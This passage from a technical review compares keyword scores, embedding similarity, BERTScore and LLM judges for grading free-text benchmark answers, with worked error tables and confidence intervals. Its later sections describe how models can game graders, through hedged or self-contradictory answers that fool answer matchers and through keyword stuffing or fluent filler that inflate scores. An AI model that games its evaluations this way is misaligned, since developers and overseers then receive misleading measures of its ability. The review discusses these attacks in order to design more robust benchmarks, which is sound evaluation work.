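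A method that checks findings one at a time agreed best with radiologists. *RadMatch* (2026) uses a language model to match each finding in one report with its counterpart in the other, then counts the unmatched findings. On one set of chest X-ray reports, its error counts had a Kendall correlation of 0.79 with the radiologists' counts, compared with 0.81 between experts. On a harder set, it reached 0.52, more than twice the correlation of the best earlier metric. For body CT scans, the correlation was 0.45 for significant errors (0.40 between experts) and 0.53 for all errors (0.69 between experts).

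### Which errors each score makes

The keyword score and embedding similarity fail in different circumstances, so neither is more valid in general. The table lists the errors to expect from each, based on the studies above and the controlled tests of paraphrase, length and reversed meaning. Most of these used related metrics instead of these two scores, so the last column is a judgement rather than a measured result.

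| Kind of answer | Keyword score | Embedding similarity | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One required name, number or code | Fails right answers that use an unlisted form | Passes wrong names and numbers if the reference is a full sentence; fails right answers if it is one word | Keyword score |
| Explanation that allows many wordings, where most wrong answers are off topic | Fails correct paraphrases | Passes some wrong answers on the right subject | Embedding similarity |
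| Rule, cause or comparison that a wrong answer can reverse | Passes reversals | Passes reversals | Neither |
| Open question with many right answers | Fails right answers that are not on the list | Cannot reliably separate other right answers from wrong ones | Neither |
| Long answer with much extra text | Passes answers that contain the terms by chance | Fails right answers diluted by the rest | Depends on the list and the encoder |

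Human grading gives some support to the first row, for single facts. Santilli and colleagues found that human graders agreed better with ROUGE-L recall than with the cosine similarity of sentence embeddings. For explanations, the support comes mainly from controlled tests of rewording, and the human ratings that Qiu and colleagues collected slightly favoured word overlap over the cosine similarity of whole-answer embeddings.

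The pass mark also affects which errors an embedding score makes. A lenient mark, like the one in the grader that Frias audited, passes many wrong answers, while a strict one fails many paraphrases. Designers have less control over a keyword score's errors, because lowering the pass mark lets some paraphrases pass, but an answer that contains none of the listed terms always scores zero.

Whether a score loses more accuracy by failing right answers or by passing wrong ones depends partly on how many answers are right. In DIVER-QA, where 73% of answers were right, BEM and the NLI model had similar accuracies of 0.823 and 0.836. BEM failed 12% of right answers and passed 32% of wrong ones, while the NLI model failed 19% and passed 10%. If these error rates held on a test where only a quarter of the answers were right, as in SciEntsBank, BEM's accuracy would fall to 0.73 and the NLI model's would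 rise to 0.88. Lenient scores therefore lose the most accuracy on hard benchmarks, where many answers are wrong, and strict scores lose the most on easy ones. As models improve on a fixed set of questions, synonyms missing from a keyword score's list cause a growing share of its errors.

The choice of score also depends on the benchmark's purpose. In a test of medical advice, a false positive can hide a dangerous answer, so a designer should prefer a score that fails too many answers over one that passes too many. A false negative is worse in a test of whether a model has a dangerous ability, because it makes the model look safer than it is.

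Errors also differ in how easily people can correct them. Per 1,000 DIVER-QA answers, the NLI model with the substring flag failed about 360, of which roughly 120 were right. A person who reread only the failures would miss about 32 wrong answers among the 640 passes, and would have to read all the passes to find them.

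## Whether the scores can rank models

Two scores can rank models the same way and still disagree on many individual answers. This could happen if a designer used both a keyword list and embedding similarity to score 100 answers from each of two models.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both scores pass the answer | 55 | 35 |
| Only the keyword score passes it | 15 | 15 |
| Only embedding similarity passes it | 15 | 15 |
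| Neither passes it | 15 | 35 |
| **Total passed by keywords** | 70 | 50 |
| **Total passed by embeddings** | 70 | 50 |

Both scores put model 1 ahead by 20 points, but they disagree on 30% of each model's answers. Cohen's kappa between them is 0.29 for model 1 and 0.40 for model 2. The totals match because, for each model, 15 answers pass only on keywords and 15 pass only on embeddings. Goel and colleagues found the same pattern with an embedding score and an LLM judge.

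Item-level and system-level agreement therefore need separate statistics. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) gives the usual formulas. Item-level agreement is the correlation between metric and human scores across models on each question, averaged over the questions. System-level agreement is the correlation across models between each model's average metric score and its average human score. Some studies instead pool every answer from every model into one item-level correlation, which mixes differences between questions with differences between models.

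System-level correlations with human ratings are usually higher than segment-level ones, because averaging cancels errors unrelated to the model. *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019) cites results for translation into English in which BLEU, a word-overlap score, correlated above 0.9 with human ratings of whole systems and below 0.5 with ratings of single segments. It suggests that BLEU may separate bad translations from the rest but not average ones from good ones. If so, BLEU's high system-level correlation depends on the comparison including some bad systems. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) compared only pairs of summarisation systems with similar automatic scores, and ROUGE's correlation with human judgement fell to about 0.

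A perfect system-level correlation can also come from a test that compares very few systems. In *Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization* (2025), a study of Indian languages, most word-overlap and embedding metrics had a Kendall correlation of 1.00 with human rankings. The other values for single tasks were 0.33 and −0.33, the pattern that three systems would produce. Three systems can be ranked in only six orders, so a metric that ranked them at random would match the human order one time in six.

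### When the averages part

The totals in the opening example agree only because the two scores make the same number of one-sided errors on each model. Suppose instead that models W and T both answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, but W writes long answers in textbook vocabulary and T writes short ones in its own words. The counts below are invented, but the direction of their differences follows from how length and paraphrase affect each score.

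| | Model W | Model T |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers that keywords pass | 54 of 60 | 48 of 60 |
| Wrong answers that keywords pass | 10 of 40 | 2 of 40 |
| **Total passed by keywords** | 64 | 50 |
| Right answers that embeddings pass | 36 of 60 | 51 of 60 |
| Wrong answers that embeddings pass | 4 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| **Total passed by embeddings** | 40 | 59 |

The keyword score puts W ahead by 14 points and embedding similarity puts T ahead by 19, although the models are equally good.

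Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, gives the exact arithmetic. If a share p of a model's answers are right, and a score passes a share α of the wrong answers and fails a share β of the right ones, the model's pass rate is off by:

b = α(1 − p) − βp

For W's keyword score, b is 0.25 × 0.4 − 0.10 × 0.6 = +0.04. For T's, it is 0.05 × 0.4 − 0.20 × 0.6 = −0.10. The difference, 0.14, is the error in the reported gap between the models, and here it accounts for the whole gap. By the same formula, if both models have the same α and β, the reported gap is the true gap multiplied by (1 − α − β). With α at 10% and β at 20%, a true lead of 20 points shrinks to 14 but cannot reverse.

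Crayton found that a scorer's error rate varied between prompts, using six models and 180 questions about things that do not exist. The scorer combined rules with an LLM judge. Its F1 over a balanced sample was 0.916, but its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% under one prompt to 33.3% under another. On 300 matched cases, the scorer's labels showed a rate of unsupported claims 9.3 points higher under one prompt than under another. With reference labels from a separate language model, the difference was 2.3 points, with an interval that included zero.

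*A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics* (von Däniken, Deriu and Cieliebak, 2024) compared human ratings with scores from XCOMET, a neural network trained to score translations, for 15 systems translating Chinese into English. XCOMET's scores for individual translations correlated highly with human ratings (0.65). But translations it scored 0.7 had an average human rating of −5.2 when they came from the best system and −10.2 when they came from the worst (ratings closer to zero are better). As a result, XCOMET ranked the worst system 12th instead of 15th and swapped the top two. The study did not test keyword lists or sentence-embedding cosine, but both react to a model's style in ways that could produce the same fault.

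### RECOM: telling answers from noise, and models from each other

In *RECOM*, Krishnappa and colleagues tested whether common metrics can both score real answers above random ones and separate one model from another, an ability called discriminative power. The questions came from AskReddit again, but this time the study included the noise floor that their February study had lacked. They gave 15,000 questions from September 2025 to five open models of 7 to 10 billion parameters and asked for answers under 50 words. They dropped every question that any model had declined, which left 11,528.

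The references were the direct human replies to each question, with a median of 14 per question. The program kept the best score against any reply for BERTScore and word overlap, and averaged the scores against all replies for cosine and MoverScore. Like BERTScore, MoverScore uses word embeddings, but it finds the smallest total change that turns all the words of one text into those of the other, and its score can be negative. The researchers got the noise floor by randomly swapping answers between questions.

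The researchers measured both jobs with Cohen's d. For a pair of models, d is the average difference in their scores per question divided by the standard deviation of those differences. The table gives the largest d for any pair, before and after they removed the effect of answer length.

| Metric | Averages of the five models | Random pairs | Largest d between models | With length removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
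| Sentence-embedding cosine (all-mpnet-base-v2) | 28.6–29.2% | 4.7% | under 0.1 | |
| BERTScore precision | 84.8–86.7% | 83.5% | 0.63 | 0.09 |
| BERTScore F1 | 85.3–86.6% | 84.2% | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| MoverScore | −2.1 to −0.8% | −6.7% | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| ROUGE-L (word overlap) | 16.7–21.8% | 12.3% | 0.40 | |
| BLEU-1 (word overlap) | 21.1–22.6% | 16.6% | under 0.14 | |

Cosine similarity separated real answers from random ones best, with a d of about 2, against about 0.8 for BERTScore precision. However, it gave the five models almost identical averages. BERTScore precision appeared to rank the models, but its order, from Qwen2.5 to Llama 3.1, almost exactly matched their order by average answer length, from shortest (11.9 words) to longest (32.8). A short answer can score high on precision because all its words can have matches in a short reply.

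To remove the effect of length, the researchers fitted one straight line relating score to word count across all five models' answers and compared what was left over. The drop from 0.63 to 0.09 shows that length is enough to account for BERTScore's ranking, but not that length caused it. The models differ so much in length that subtracting the line also removes any real advantage the terse models had. MoverScore still separated the models after the same adjustment, but it was only moderately good at telling real answers from random ones.

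A benchmark can rank models even when d is small, because averages over many questions are precise. If the paired d is 0.63, about 10 questions are enough for a 95% interval to exclude zero. At 0.09, it takes about 475. *RECOM* had 11,528, so nearly every difference in the study is statistically significant, including ones too small to matter. A minor change in the scoring can also easily reverse a small difference. With all-mpnet-base-v2, Llama 3.1 had the highest average cosine and Mistral the lowest, but Mistral moved to first when each answer was scored by its best match among the replies instead of its average over them. With a second encoder, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, Falcon3 came first and Mistral was a close second.

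Three LLM judges gave similar results on 1,000 of the questions, rating answers from 1 to 5. For relevance to the question, real answers averaged 4.1 to 4.6 and random ones 1.2. For faithfulness to the human replies, real answers averaged 2.9 to 3.2 and random ones 1.1 to 1.2. The largest d between models was 0.40 to 0.57 on relevance but only 0.10 to 0.16 on faithfulness. Models with longer answers scored higher on relevance, whereas BERTScore favored shorter answers, so choosing between these two methods would in effect mean choosing whether to reward brevity.

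Krishnappa and colleagues suggest that contrastive training explains the trade-off, because it pulls all texts on a subject together and leaves little distance between on-topic answers. They did not test this with a sentence encoder trained differently. The five models may also be about equally good, since nobody ranked them independently and the judges barely separated them either. The study had no human ratings, and most of its questions asked for opinions or experiences, where an answer can match the replies without being correct. It also did not test a curated keyword list. Its appendix includes an undefined "keyword overlap" score, but no expert had chosen terms for these questions.

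Cosine scores vary more when answers differ in correctness. *From Small to Large*, the study of medical questions, compared different models' answers to the same question using all-MiniLM-L6-v2, one of the encoders in *RECOM*. Answers that an LLM judge accepted had a cosine 0.345 higher than those it rejected, while random pairs averaged 0.100. The study encoded only the short phrase after "Answer:", which removed most differences in length. Cosine's AUROC for separating accepted from rejected answers ranged from 0.84 to 0.88 across the 12 models. The range for a word-overlap score was 0.79 to 0.88, so its performance varied somewhat more between models.

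### Colombian law: fifteen models on factual questions

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 models that clearly differ in quality, with accuracy from 57.7% to 90.5% on 305 multiple-choice questions. The models also answered 737 free-text questions that had expert reference answers. The main measure of the free-text answers was a correctness score, which ranged from 0.309 to 0.451 across the models. Three quarters of the score's weight was on a comparison of each answer's claims with the reference, and one quarter was on embedding similarity. The score was averaged over two LLM judges.

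Average BERTScores ranged only from 0.699 to 0.717, and the researchers concluded that the metric had little power to distinguish the models. But scores in a narrow range can still rank models usefully. The published averages give a rank correlation of about 0.68 between BERTScore and the correctness score. Of the 105 pairs of models, BERTScore puts 78 in the same order as the correctness score, reverses 21 and ties the other six.

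Some of those reversals are large. Qwen2.5 72B ties for third on BERTScore with Gemini 3.1 Pro, but is 12th on correctness, where Gemini is second. Llama 3.3 70B is last on BERTScore and 10th on correctness. Multiple-choice accuracy predicted free-text correctness much better, with a rank correlation of 0.94. The correlation was −0.46 for a separate rating of how directly an answer addressed its question, on which Qwen2.5 72B came first. BERTScore can also make differences between models look small. On two sets of Greek exam questions, *Pass or Fail?* (2026) found BERTScore averages between 64% and 71%, while an LLM judge gave one model 31% and another 83%.

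The Colombian benchmark also shows that two reasonable scores can rank models similarly while agreeing much less on single answers. A second judge, GPT-5.4, graded answers to 350 of the questions against lists of required ideas. Its ranking of the 15 models had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the ranking by correctness score, but the correlation on single answers was only 0.56.

To check the judge, a legal expert and two students graded 323 of the same answers without seeing its verdicts or the models' names. Their ranking of the models correlated at 0.88 with the judge's. The judge was about half a point stricter on the five-point scale and rated 8.8% of answers useful to a lawyer, compared with 41.8% for the humans. It could therefore rank the models fairly well, but it did not give a realistic estimate of how good they were. The human ranking is also imprecise because it rests on only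 about 21 answers per model. Nobody compared BERTScore with the human grades directly.

Length may have helped some models here too, though in the opposite direction to its effect on BERTScore in *RECOM*. Models with longer answers had higher correctness scores, with a rank correlation of 0.78. Manrique and colleagues think that stronger models write more and score higher because the additional content is correct. This is reasonable, but they could not distinguish it from a bias towards length. The study did not report scores from a curated keyword list or a sentence-embedding cosine used alone, so its results don't show how well either would rank the models. Since many of the hardest questions asked for a judge's name or an article number, a keyword list might have ranked the models well on those.

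### Confidence intervals for a difference

A gap between two averages can come from the particular questions in the benchmark. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a sample from a much larger set and recommends comparing the models question by question. The program subtracts one model's score from the other's on each question, then computes:

95% interval = average difference ± 1.96 × (standard deviation of the differences / √n)

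This works for raw cosines as well as for pass-or-fail scores. For pass-or-fail scores, *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) uses an equivalent formula that needs only two counts, c for the questions that only the first model passes and b for those that only the second passes:

gap = (c − b) / n, standard error = √(b + c − (c − b)²/n) / n

In the opening example, suppose that under keyword matching model 1 alone passes 30 questions and model 2 alone passes 10. The gap is 20 points and the standard error is √(40 − 4)/100 = 0.06, so the interval runs from about 8 to 32 points. If the counts were 22 and 2, the gap would be the same, but the interval would narrow to about 11 to 29 points because the models' results would differ on fewer questions. With counts of 21 and 15, the gap is 6 points and the interval runs from about −6 to 18, so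 either model could be better.

Questions that share a passage or topic widen the confidence interval. A model tends to get them right or wrong together, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated questions. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for this made the standard error about three times as large.

Models with similar performance often can't be ranked reliably, even on hundreds of questions. In the Colombian benchmark, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro led on free-text correctness but did not differ significantly from each other, nor did most models in the middle of the table. The models formed tiers, so a BERTScore ranking that reorders the middle is less misleading than one that places Qwen2.5 72B level with Gemini.

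These intervals reflect only the random variation in which questions the benchmark contains, not scoring errors that favour one model. If models W and T answered 1,000 questions with the same error rates as before, the interval would show a lead of 10 to 18 points for W under the keyword score and 15 to 23 points for T under embedding similarity. More questions would narrow both intervals without moving them closer to the true gap of zero.

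People can detect this by grading both models' answers to a shared sample of questions and computing an interval for the error in the gap between their scores. Crayton did so with the reference model's labels and found that the scorer had overstated the 2.3-point difference by 7.0 points, with an interval from 1.3 to 12.8. Correcting the scores is harder. In simulations, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) found that when a judge was more accurate on one model than on the other, applying the same correction to both could make the comparison worse than no correction. Correcting each model separately avoids that problem but needs many graded answers. When Crayton did this for another pair of prompts, with 48 graded answers per prompt, the interval for the corrected difference ran from −14.6 to 19.7 points.

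## Using several metrics together in a benchmark

Adding questions does not correct a score whose errors favour one model, so designers often compute several scores and compare them. This approach assumes that each score makes known kinds of errors and that different scores make errors on different answers, so a disagreement between scores marks an answer that a person should read. The tests of reworded, reversed and padded answers support the first assumption. The second assumption and the usefulness of disagreements depend on how much the scores' errors overlap, and no published study appears to have measured this for a curated keyword list and a sentence-embedding cosine.

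### How much a second score adds

Suppose a benchmark requires answers to pass both a keyword score and an embedding similarity score. The keyword score alone passes 10% of wrong answers, and embedding similarity alone passes 20%. If the errors are independent, 0.10 × 0.20 = 2% of wrong answers pass both. If the errors overlap completely, every wrong answer that passes on keywords also passes on embeddings, so 10% pass both, the same as with the keyword score alone.

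Suppose the keyword score rejects 30% of right answers and embedding similarity rejects 15%. Requiring both passes then rejects 1 − 0.70 × 0.85 = 40.5% of right answers if the errors are independent, and 30% if they overlap completely. With independent errors, accepting a pass on either score rejects only 0.30 × 0.15 = 4.5% of right answers, but if the two scores reject 90% and 80% of wrong answers, it also accepts 1 − 0.90 × 0.80 = 28% of wrong ones.

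The table gives the number of wrong verdicts per 100 answers if 60 of the answers are right. In the last row, a person reads every answer on which the scores disagree and always grades it correctly.

| Rule | Independent errors | Complete overlap | Overlap on wrong answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword score alone | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| Embedding similarity alone | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| Both must pass | 25 | 22 | 28 |
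| Either may pass | 14 | 17 | 11 |
| A person reads disagreements | 3.5 (reads 32) | 13 (reads 13) | 7 (reads 26) |

The last column is probably closest to how these two scores behave. Answer C, which gives water the lower density, passes both because it repeats the reference's vocabulary, and most other answers that reverse the reference's claim will do the same. Right answers tend to fail each score for a different reason. Answer B fails on keywords because of its wording, while the one-word answer "Canberra" fails on embeddings because of its length. A second score of this kind therefore recovers right answers but does little to catch fluent wrong ones. Accepting answers that pass either score then makes the fewest errors of the automatic rules, but only if enough of the answers are right. With 25 right answers in 100, the keyword score alone would make 15 errors, accepting either would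 make 16 and requiring both would make 18.

The two metrics also mark down some of the same correct answers, because the keyword list and the reference usually come from the same expert and have the same gaps. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* examined 26 answers that reference-based labels marked wrong but human annotators found factually correct. On average, LLM judges given only the references scored these answers 0.29 to 0.34, while judges also given retrieved facts scored them 0.65 to 0.78. A keyword list taken from an incomplete reference would fail such answers too. Having one expert write the reference and another write the keywords should reduce the overlap.

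Researchers have measured overlapping errors among LLM judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families classify pairs of sentences that 100 people had already labelled. The average correlation between two judges' errors, φ, was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that k judges are worth:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

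The majority vote of the nine judges was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single judge on 71.8%. If the judges had made errors independently at the same rates, the vote would have been right on about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. *STRIVE* (2026), a study of how well models judge plausibility, found that a majority vote could do worse than its best member. In one group of judges, the vote was 33% accurate and the best member 47%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among accurate models and among models from the same developer.

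A keyword search and an encoder differ more than two language models do, so their errors may overlap less. But if their errors on wrong answers also had a correlation of 0.39, both would accept about 6.7% of wrong answers, more than three times as many as if their errors were independent.

Overlap also weakens the third premise, because a person who reads only the disagreements never sees the shared errors. In the table, complete overlap raises the number of missed errors from 3.5 to 13. To find these errors, people must also grade some of the agreements. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* shows how to do this without labelling every answer. Of 998 answers, its annotators labelled all 167 on which the paper's new grader disagreed with any of three LLM judges, plus 233 drawn at random from the other 831. Each of the 233 counted for about 3.6 answers in the error estimates.

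### Ways to combine the scores

Reporting the scores separately preserves the most information. Seth and colleagues did this for their cancer-coding chatbot, so readers could see that text similarity rose on harder questions while LLM judges' ratings fell, a conflict that a single total would have hidden. But separate scores can produce different rankings, and a developer can then quote the more flattering one. Naming the primary score before any model runs prevents this. Goel and colleagues used their second score only to check whether a conclusion they had reached with an LLM judge still held.

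The second score need not measure similarity. *Judge Like Human Examiners* uses a language model to compute a coverage score and a conflict score, which is the weighted share of the expert's points that an answer contradicts. If the density point has a weight of 3 and the hydrogen-bond and lattice points have a weight of 1 each, answer C should get a coverage of 2/5 and a conflict of 3/5, whereas a weighted keyword score gives it 5/5. Coverage agreed better than conflict with the reference rankings on seven of ten datasets, but GPT-4o, not people, produced those rankings.

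Requiring both scores to pass suits benchmarks where a false positive is much worse than a false negative, as in medical advice. Accepting either suits questions with short answers, provided the designer stops models from passing by copying out the entire source passage. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) passes an answer that contains the whole reference or has a token F1 of at least 0.8. It applies the containment rule only to answers no longer than five times the reference or the reference plus 15 tokens, whichever is larger, so a one-word reference allows 16 tokens. Looser matching can let wrong answers through even when answers are short. In the pilot for *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, exact match failed 48 of 115 right answers and passed none of 26 wrong ones. Accepting any answer that contained a reference reduced the failures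 to 19 but passed two wrong answers.

A cascade runs a cheap score first and a more expensive one only when needed. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026), a training method for language models, grades search questions by exact match and sends only the misses to an LLM judge. *A Four-Axis Trustworthiness Benchmark for LLM-as-Judge in Principle-Based Regulation* (2026) sends the judge every case whose keyword score falls between 0.4 and 0.6. It uses keywords for the first stage because the raw scores from a small sentence encoder all fell between 0.476 and 0.522, too narrow a range for setting a borderline band. A cascade saves money but cannot correct the first score's mistakes on cases that are not sent to the judge. For example, Answer C has all three keywords, so it would never reach the judge.

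A weighted average combines several metrics into one score per answer. *CCQA* (2025), which selects among a model's candidate solutions, adds 0.4 times BLEU to 0.6 times an embedding cosine similarity. The average doesn't show how much each metric contributed. With equal weights, an answer with a keyword score of 1.0 and a similarity of 0.4 gets 0.70, and so does an answer with those scores reversed. The first may be a correct one-word answer and the second a wrong answer on the right subject.

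The nominal weights in an average can also differ from the effective ones. If the standard deviation is 0.30 for keyword scores and 0.05 for cosines from an encoder that crowds its embeddings together, then under equal nominal weights the keyword scores contribute six times as much variation. The designer can correct this by first subtracting each metric's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, keeping both values fixed when new models join the benchmark.

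A designer can fit the weights to human grades instead of choosing them by hand. *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts with fewer than 100 human ratings. It writes 17 candidate LLM judges for the task, adds suitable metrics from a bank of 48, standardises all the scores and finds the weighted sum that varies most closely with the ratings. It then keeps the metrics with the largest weights and fits them again. With Qwen3-32B as the underlying model, its Kendall correlation with human ratings on five tasks ranged from 0.15 to 0.38, ahead of a single LLM judge on each. An older system that fits weights to a fixed set of metrics did much worse, with correlations of −0.21 for product descriptions and −0.12 for travel plans. None of its metrics suited those tasks, and fitting weights can't add anything the metrics don't measure.

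Simpler trained combinations also have a mixed record. Frias's model, which combined cosine similarity and word overlap, failed on separately written text. Adding a substring flag to Balamurali and Cheng's NLI model raised its accuracy by about one point. On SciEntsBank, Zhao and Li gained almost nothing by combining length with overlap measures.

### SMILE: a keyword score and a semantic score in one

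*SMILE*, which researchers at Salesforce published in November 2025, is the most direct attempt to join the two kinds of score. It is meant for factual questions with short reference answers. Before any scoring, a small language model turns each reference into a full sentence, so the reference "8" becomes a sentence saying that the conversion rate is 8. The program then computes two subscores, in which "sim" is the cosine rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

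- semantic subscore = sim(answer, full-sentence reference)
- keyword subscore = ½ × (1 if the answer contains the short reference, otherwise 0) + ½ × the highest sim between the short reference and any phrase in the answer
- SMILE = 0.3 × semantic subscore + 0.7 × keyword subscore

The paper's final formula also halves the total, which must be a mistake because the score is supposed to reach 1. The program sorts the scores into six grades from 0 to 5 and passes an answer at 4 or above. Its "keyword" is the reference itself, not a curated list of required terms.

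Four of the paper's authors graded 225 answers, 25 from each of nine datasets of questions about texts, images and videos. The table shows the Pearson correlation between those grades and several scores that use the original short references.

| Score | All nine datasets | MuSiQue (text) | DocVQA (scanned documents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference appears in the answer | 0.590 | 0.890 | 0.375 |
| Sentence-embedding cosine | 0.486 | 0.363 | 0.852 |
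| BERTScore | 0.382 | 0.411 | 0.677 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.683 | 0.764 | 0.761 |
| SMILE | 0.761 | 0.950 | 0.914 |

The string check and the cosine did well on different datasets, which is some of the best evidence that such scores can make different errors. However, each figure is rough because there were only 25 answers per dataset. With full-sentence references, SMILE's lead over the GPT-4o judge shrank to 0.006 (0.790 against 0.784). On a separate collection of about 10,000 graded answers, the two were again nearly level, at 0.816 and 0.821.

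The SMILE paper is inconsistent about which of the metric's two subscores matters more. Removing one lowered the overall correlation only from 0.790 to 0.782, while removing the other lowered it to 0.415. According to the text, the keyword subscore matters more, but the labels in the results table imply that the semantic one does. In a separate test, performance fell as the semantic weight rose above 0.5, which supports the text, so the table labels are probably swapped.

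The formula also gives the semantic subscore very little influence. An answer that contains the reference string has a keyword subscore of 1 and a total of at least 0.70, while any other answer can reach at most 0.65. As printed, the formula therefore ranks every answer that contains the string above every answer that lacks it. "The capital isn't Canberra" would score close to 1, and a correct synonym would score lower. The published pass rates don't quite fit this, since SMILE passed fewer answers than the plain string check on three datasets and more on the other six. The program that produced those rates probably differs from the printed formula.

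The researchers note that SMILE does not use the passage or image behind a question, that it depends on the quality of the generated sentences, and that they tested it only on factual questions. Their results are therefore weak evidence about how well it scores explanations, such as the one for why ice floats.

### Whether a language model makes both scores unnecessary

A language model that receives the question, the reference and the answer can consider how the answer relates its terms, which keyword matching and embedding similarity do not. Chandak and colleagues call this answer matching and tested it in July 2025. They hand-graded 800 free-text answers from four models to questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. They then compared several automatic methods with the human grades on the 493 MMLU-Pro and 126 GPQA-Diamond questions that both annotators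 considered specific enough to have a single correct answer. Recent large models used for answer matching agreed with a human grader about as well as a second human did, and even the small Qwen3-4B came close.

Access to the reference answer accounted for most of the difference. On mathematics problems, where a program can verify the answers, DeepSeek-V3 had a Scott's π of 0.98 as a matcher and 0.72 as a judge without the reference. Without references, more than 80% of the errors that strong judges made on the hand-graded answers were false positives. The study did not test a curated keyword list or an embedding cosine, so it shows that matchers are good but not how much better they are than either.

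Chandak and colleagues left open whether a model could trick a matcher with vague or multiple answers. Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Gaming the Answer Matcher*. They told two models to answer in four ways: normally, at length, with several possible answers when unsure, or with the right answer first and a contradictory one later. Four matchers then graded the answers against the references. Manipulated answers nearly always scored lower on average than normal ones. The exception was the small matcher Gemma-2-2B, which gave inflated scores on GPQA. When matchers gave a yes-or-no verdict, hedging turned a failure into a pass on at most 9.4% of GPQA questions. When they gave a score from 0 to 1, hedging raised the score on 13% to 49% of them, though some rises were as small as 0.1. Each attack used one fixed prompt, so the result is weak evidence about a model that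 searches for weaknesses.

An example answer in that study's prompts says that the capital of Spain is Madrid and then that people point to Barcelona. Keyword matching on "Madrid" gives this answer full marks. On short factual answers, a good matcher is therefore better than keyword matching or embedding similarity, and a designer with the resources to run one should use it as the primary score.

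Lee, Hwang and Kang (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced references with incorrect ones and found that model judges often disregarded a reference that conflicted with what they had learned in training. Changing the prompt did not fix this. A keyword program always follows the reference, which is better when the benchmark deliberately tests a local rule or an invented fact, and worse when the reference is out of date. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), a study of what models can recall, graders built on Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 agreed on 98.2% of 4,160 responses, but they could still share the same errors.

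The remaining reasons to use deterministic scores are their low cost, repeatability and ease of auditing. Cost is the weakest of these for an ordinary benchmark. Chandak and colleagues found that generating the answers cost far more than matching them, and that a benchmark with free-text answers and a matcher could be cheaper than its multiple-choice version because models wrote less. Cost matters more when developers score every saved version of a model during training. Scoring one video dataset once with GPT-4o cost the SMILE researchers about $12, so scoring 100 versions on ten such datasets would cost about $12,000.

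A keyword search gives the same result on every run. LLM graders' scores can vary, but in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* they differed between two runs by an average of only 0.014 to 0.021 on a 0-to-1 scale. Missing verdicts can be a bigger problem. In the regulation benchmark, the judge returned unusable output for 7% to 16% of the original scenarios.

The best reason to keep a keyword score in a benchmark is that people can audit it. *SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, argues that a grader must apply a stated standard and justify the result, and that agreeing with human graders is not enough. A keyword list applies a stated standard and partly justifies the result, because anyone can see which term was missing, whereas a cosine similarity of 0.74 gives no reason for the grade.

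Keyword and embedding scores can also help identify verdicts where the judge may be wrong, such as a pass for an answer with none of the expected keywords or a fail for one with all of them. How well this works depends on the task. In *From Small to Large*, the average cosine of answers that the judge passed was 0.41 higher than that of answers it failed. When models had to reconstruct a whole question from its answer, the gap was only 0.14, so a low cosine for a passed answer was a much weaker sign that the judge had erred.

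### When a score becomes a target

Once developers train or tune a model to raise a score, a correlation measured on ordinary answers no longer shows that the score is valid. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, also test how metrics respond to edited texts. A good metric's score should fall when someone removes information from a text, and should not rise when someone adds empty filler, rephrases the text or exaggerates its claims.

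LLM judges with access to references correlated best with human ratings, at 0.21 to 0.63 on four datasets of peer reviews, summaries and medical answers, while ROUGE-L, BLEU and BERTScore ranged from −0.33 to 0.26. Yet the manipulations raised the judges' scores in 18 to 26 of 30 tests, depending on the judge. This seems to contradict Khatore and colleagues, but they asked for a yes-or-no match with a short reference, whereas the judges here rated the quality of long texts, where style can influence the grade more.

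The metric that Xu and colleagues propose resisted all 30 manipulations. It splits the reference into statements and asks a language model whether the answer supports each one. It then subtracts, as a noise floor, the support that the same answer gives to statements from an unrelated reference. Generic text supports both sets of statements about equally, so it scores near zero. The metric's correlations with human ratings, between 0.20 and 0.47, were lower than those of the best judges.

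Neither study tested a keyword list or an embedding cosine under manipulation, but both are easier to manipulate than a judge. Keyword stuffing raises a keyword score, and fluent, on-topic sentences in the reference's style raise an embedding score. One answer can do both, so combining the scores offers little protection. Designers can keep the references and keyword lists private, limit answer length, and regrade a small sample by hand for each new generation of models. If the average keyword score rises but hand-graded accuracy does not, the score has stopped measuring correctness. Chandak and colleagues suggest also reporting a test that is harder to manipulate, so that a model that excels only on the main test attracts suspicion.

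### A design procedure

1. Define correctness before looking at any answers. The eight classes of answer from Yotkova and colleagues make a useful checklist, because the designer has to decide what grade each class deserves. Questions with many valid answers need either a list of alternatives or a judge that can look up facts.

2. Write a short reference and a full-sentence reference for each question, and have a different expert write the keyword groups. Include the words that determine the answer, such as "withhold" or the exact number, and check every key against a current source.

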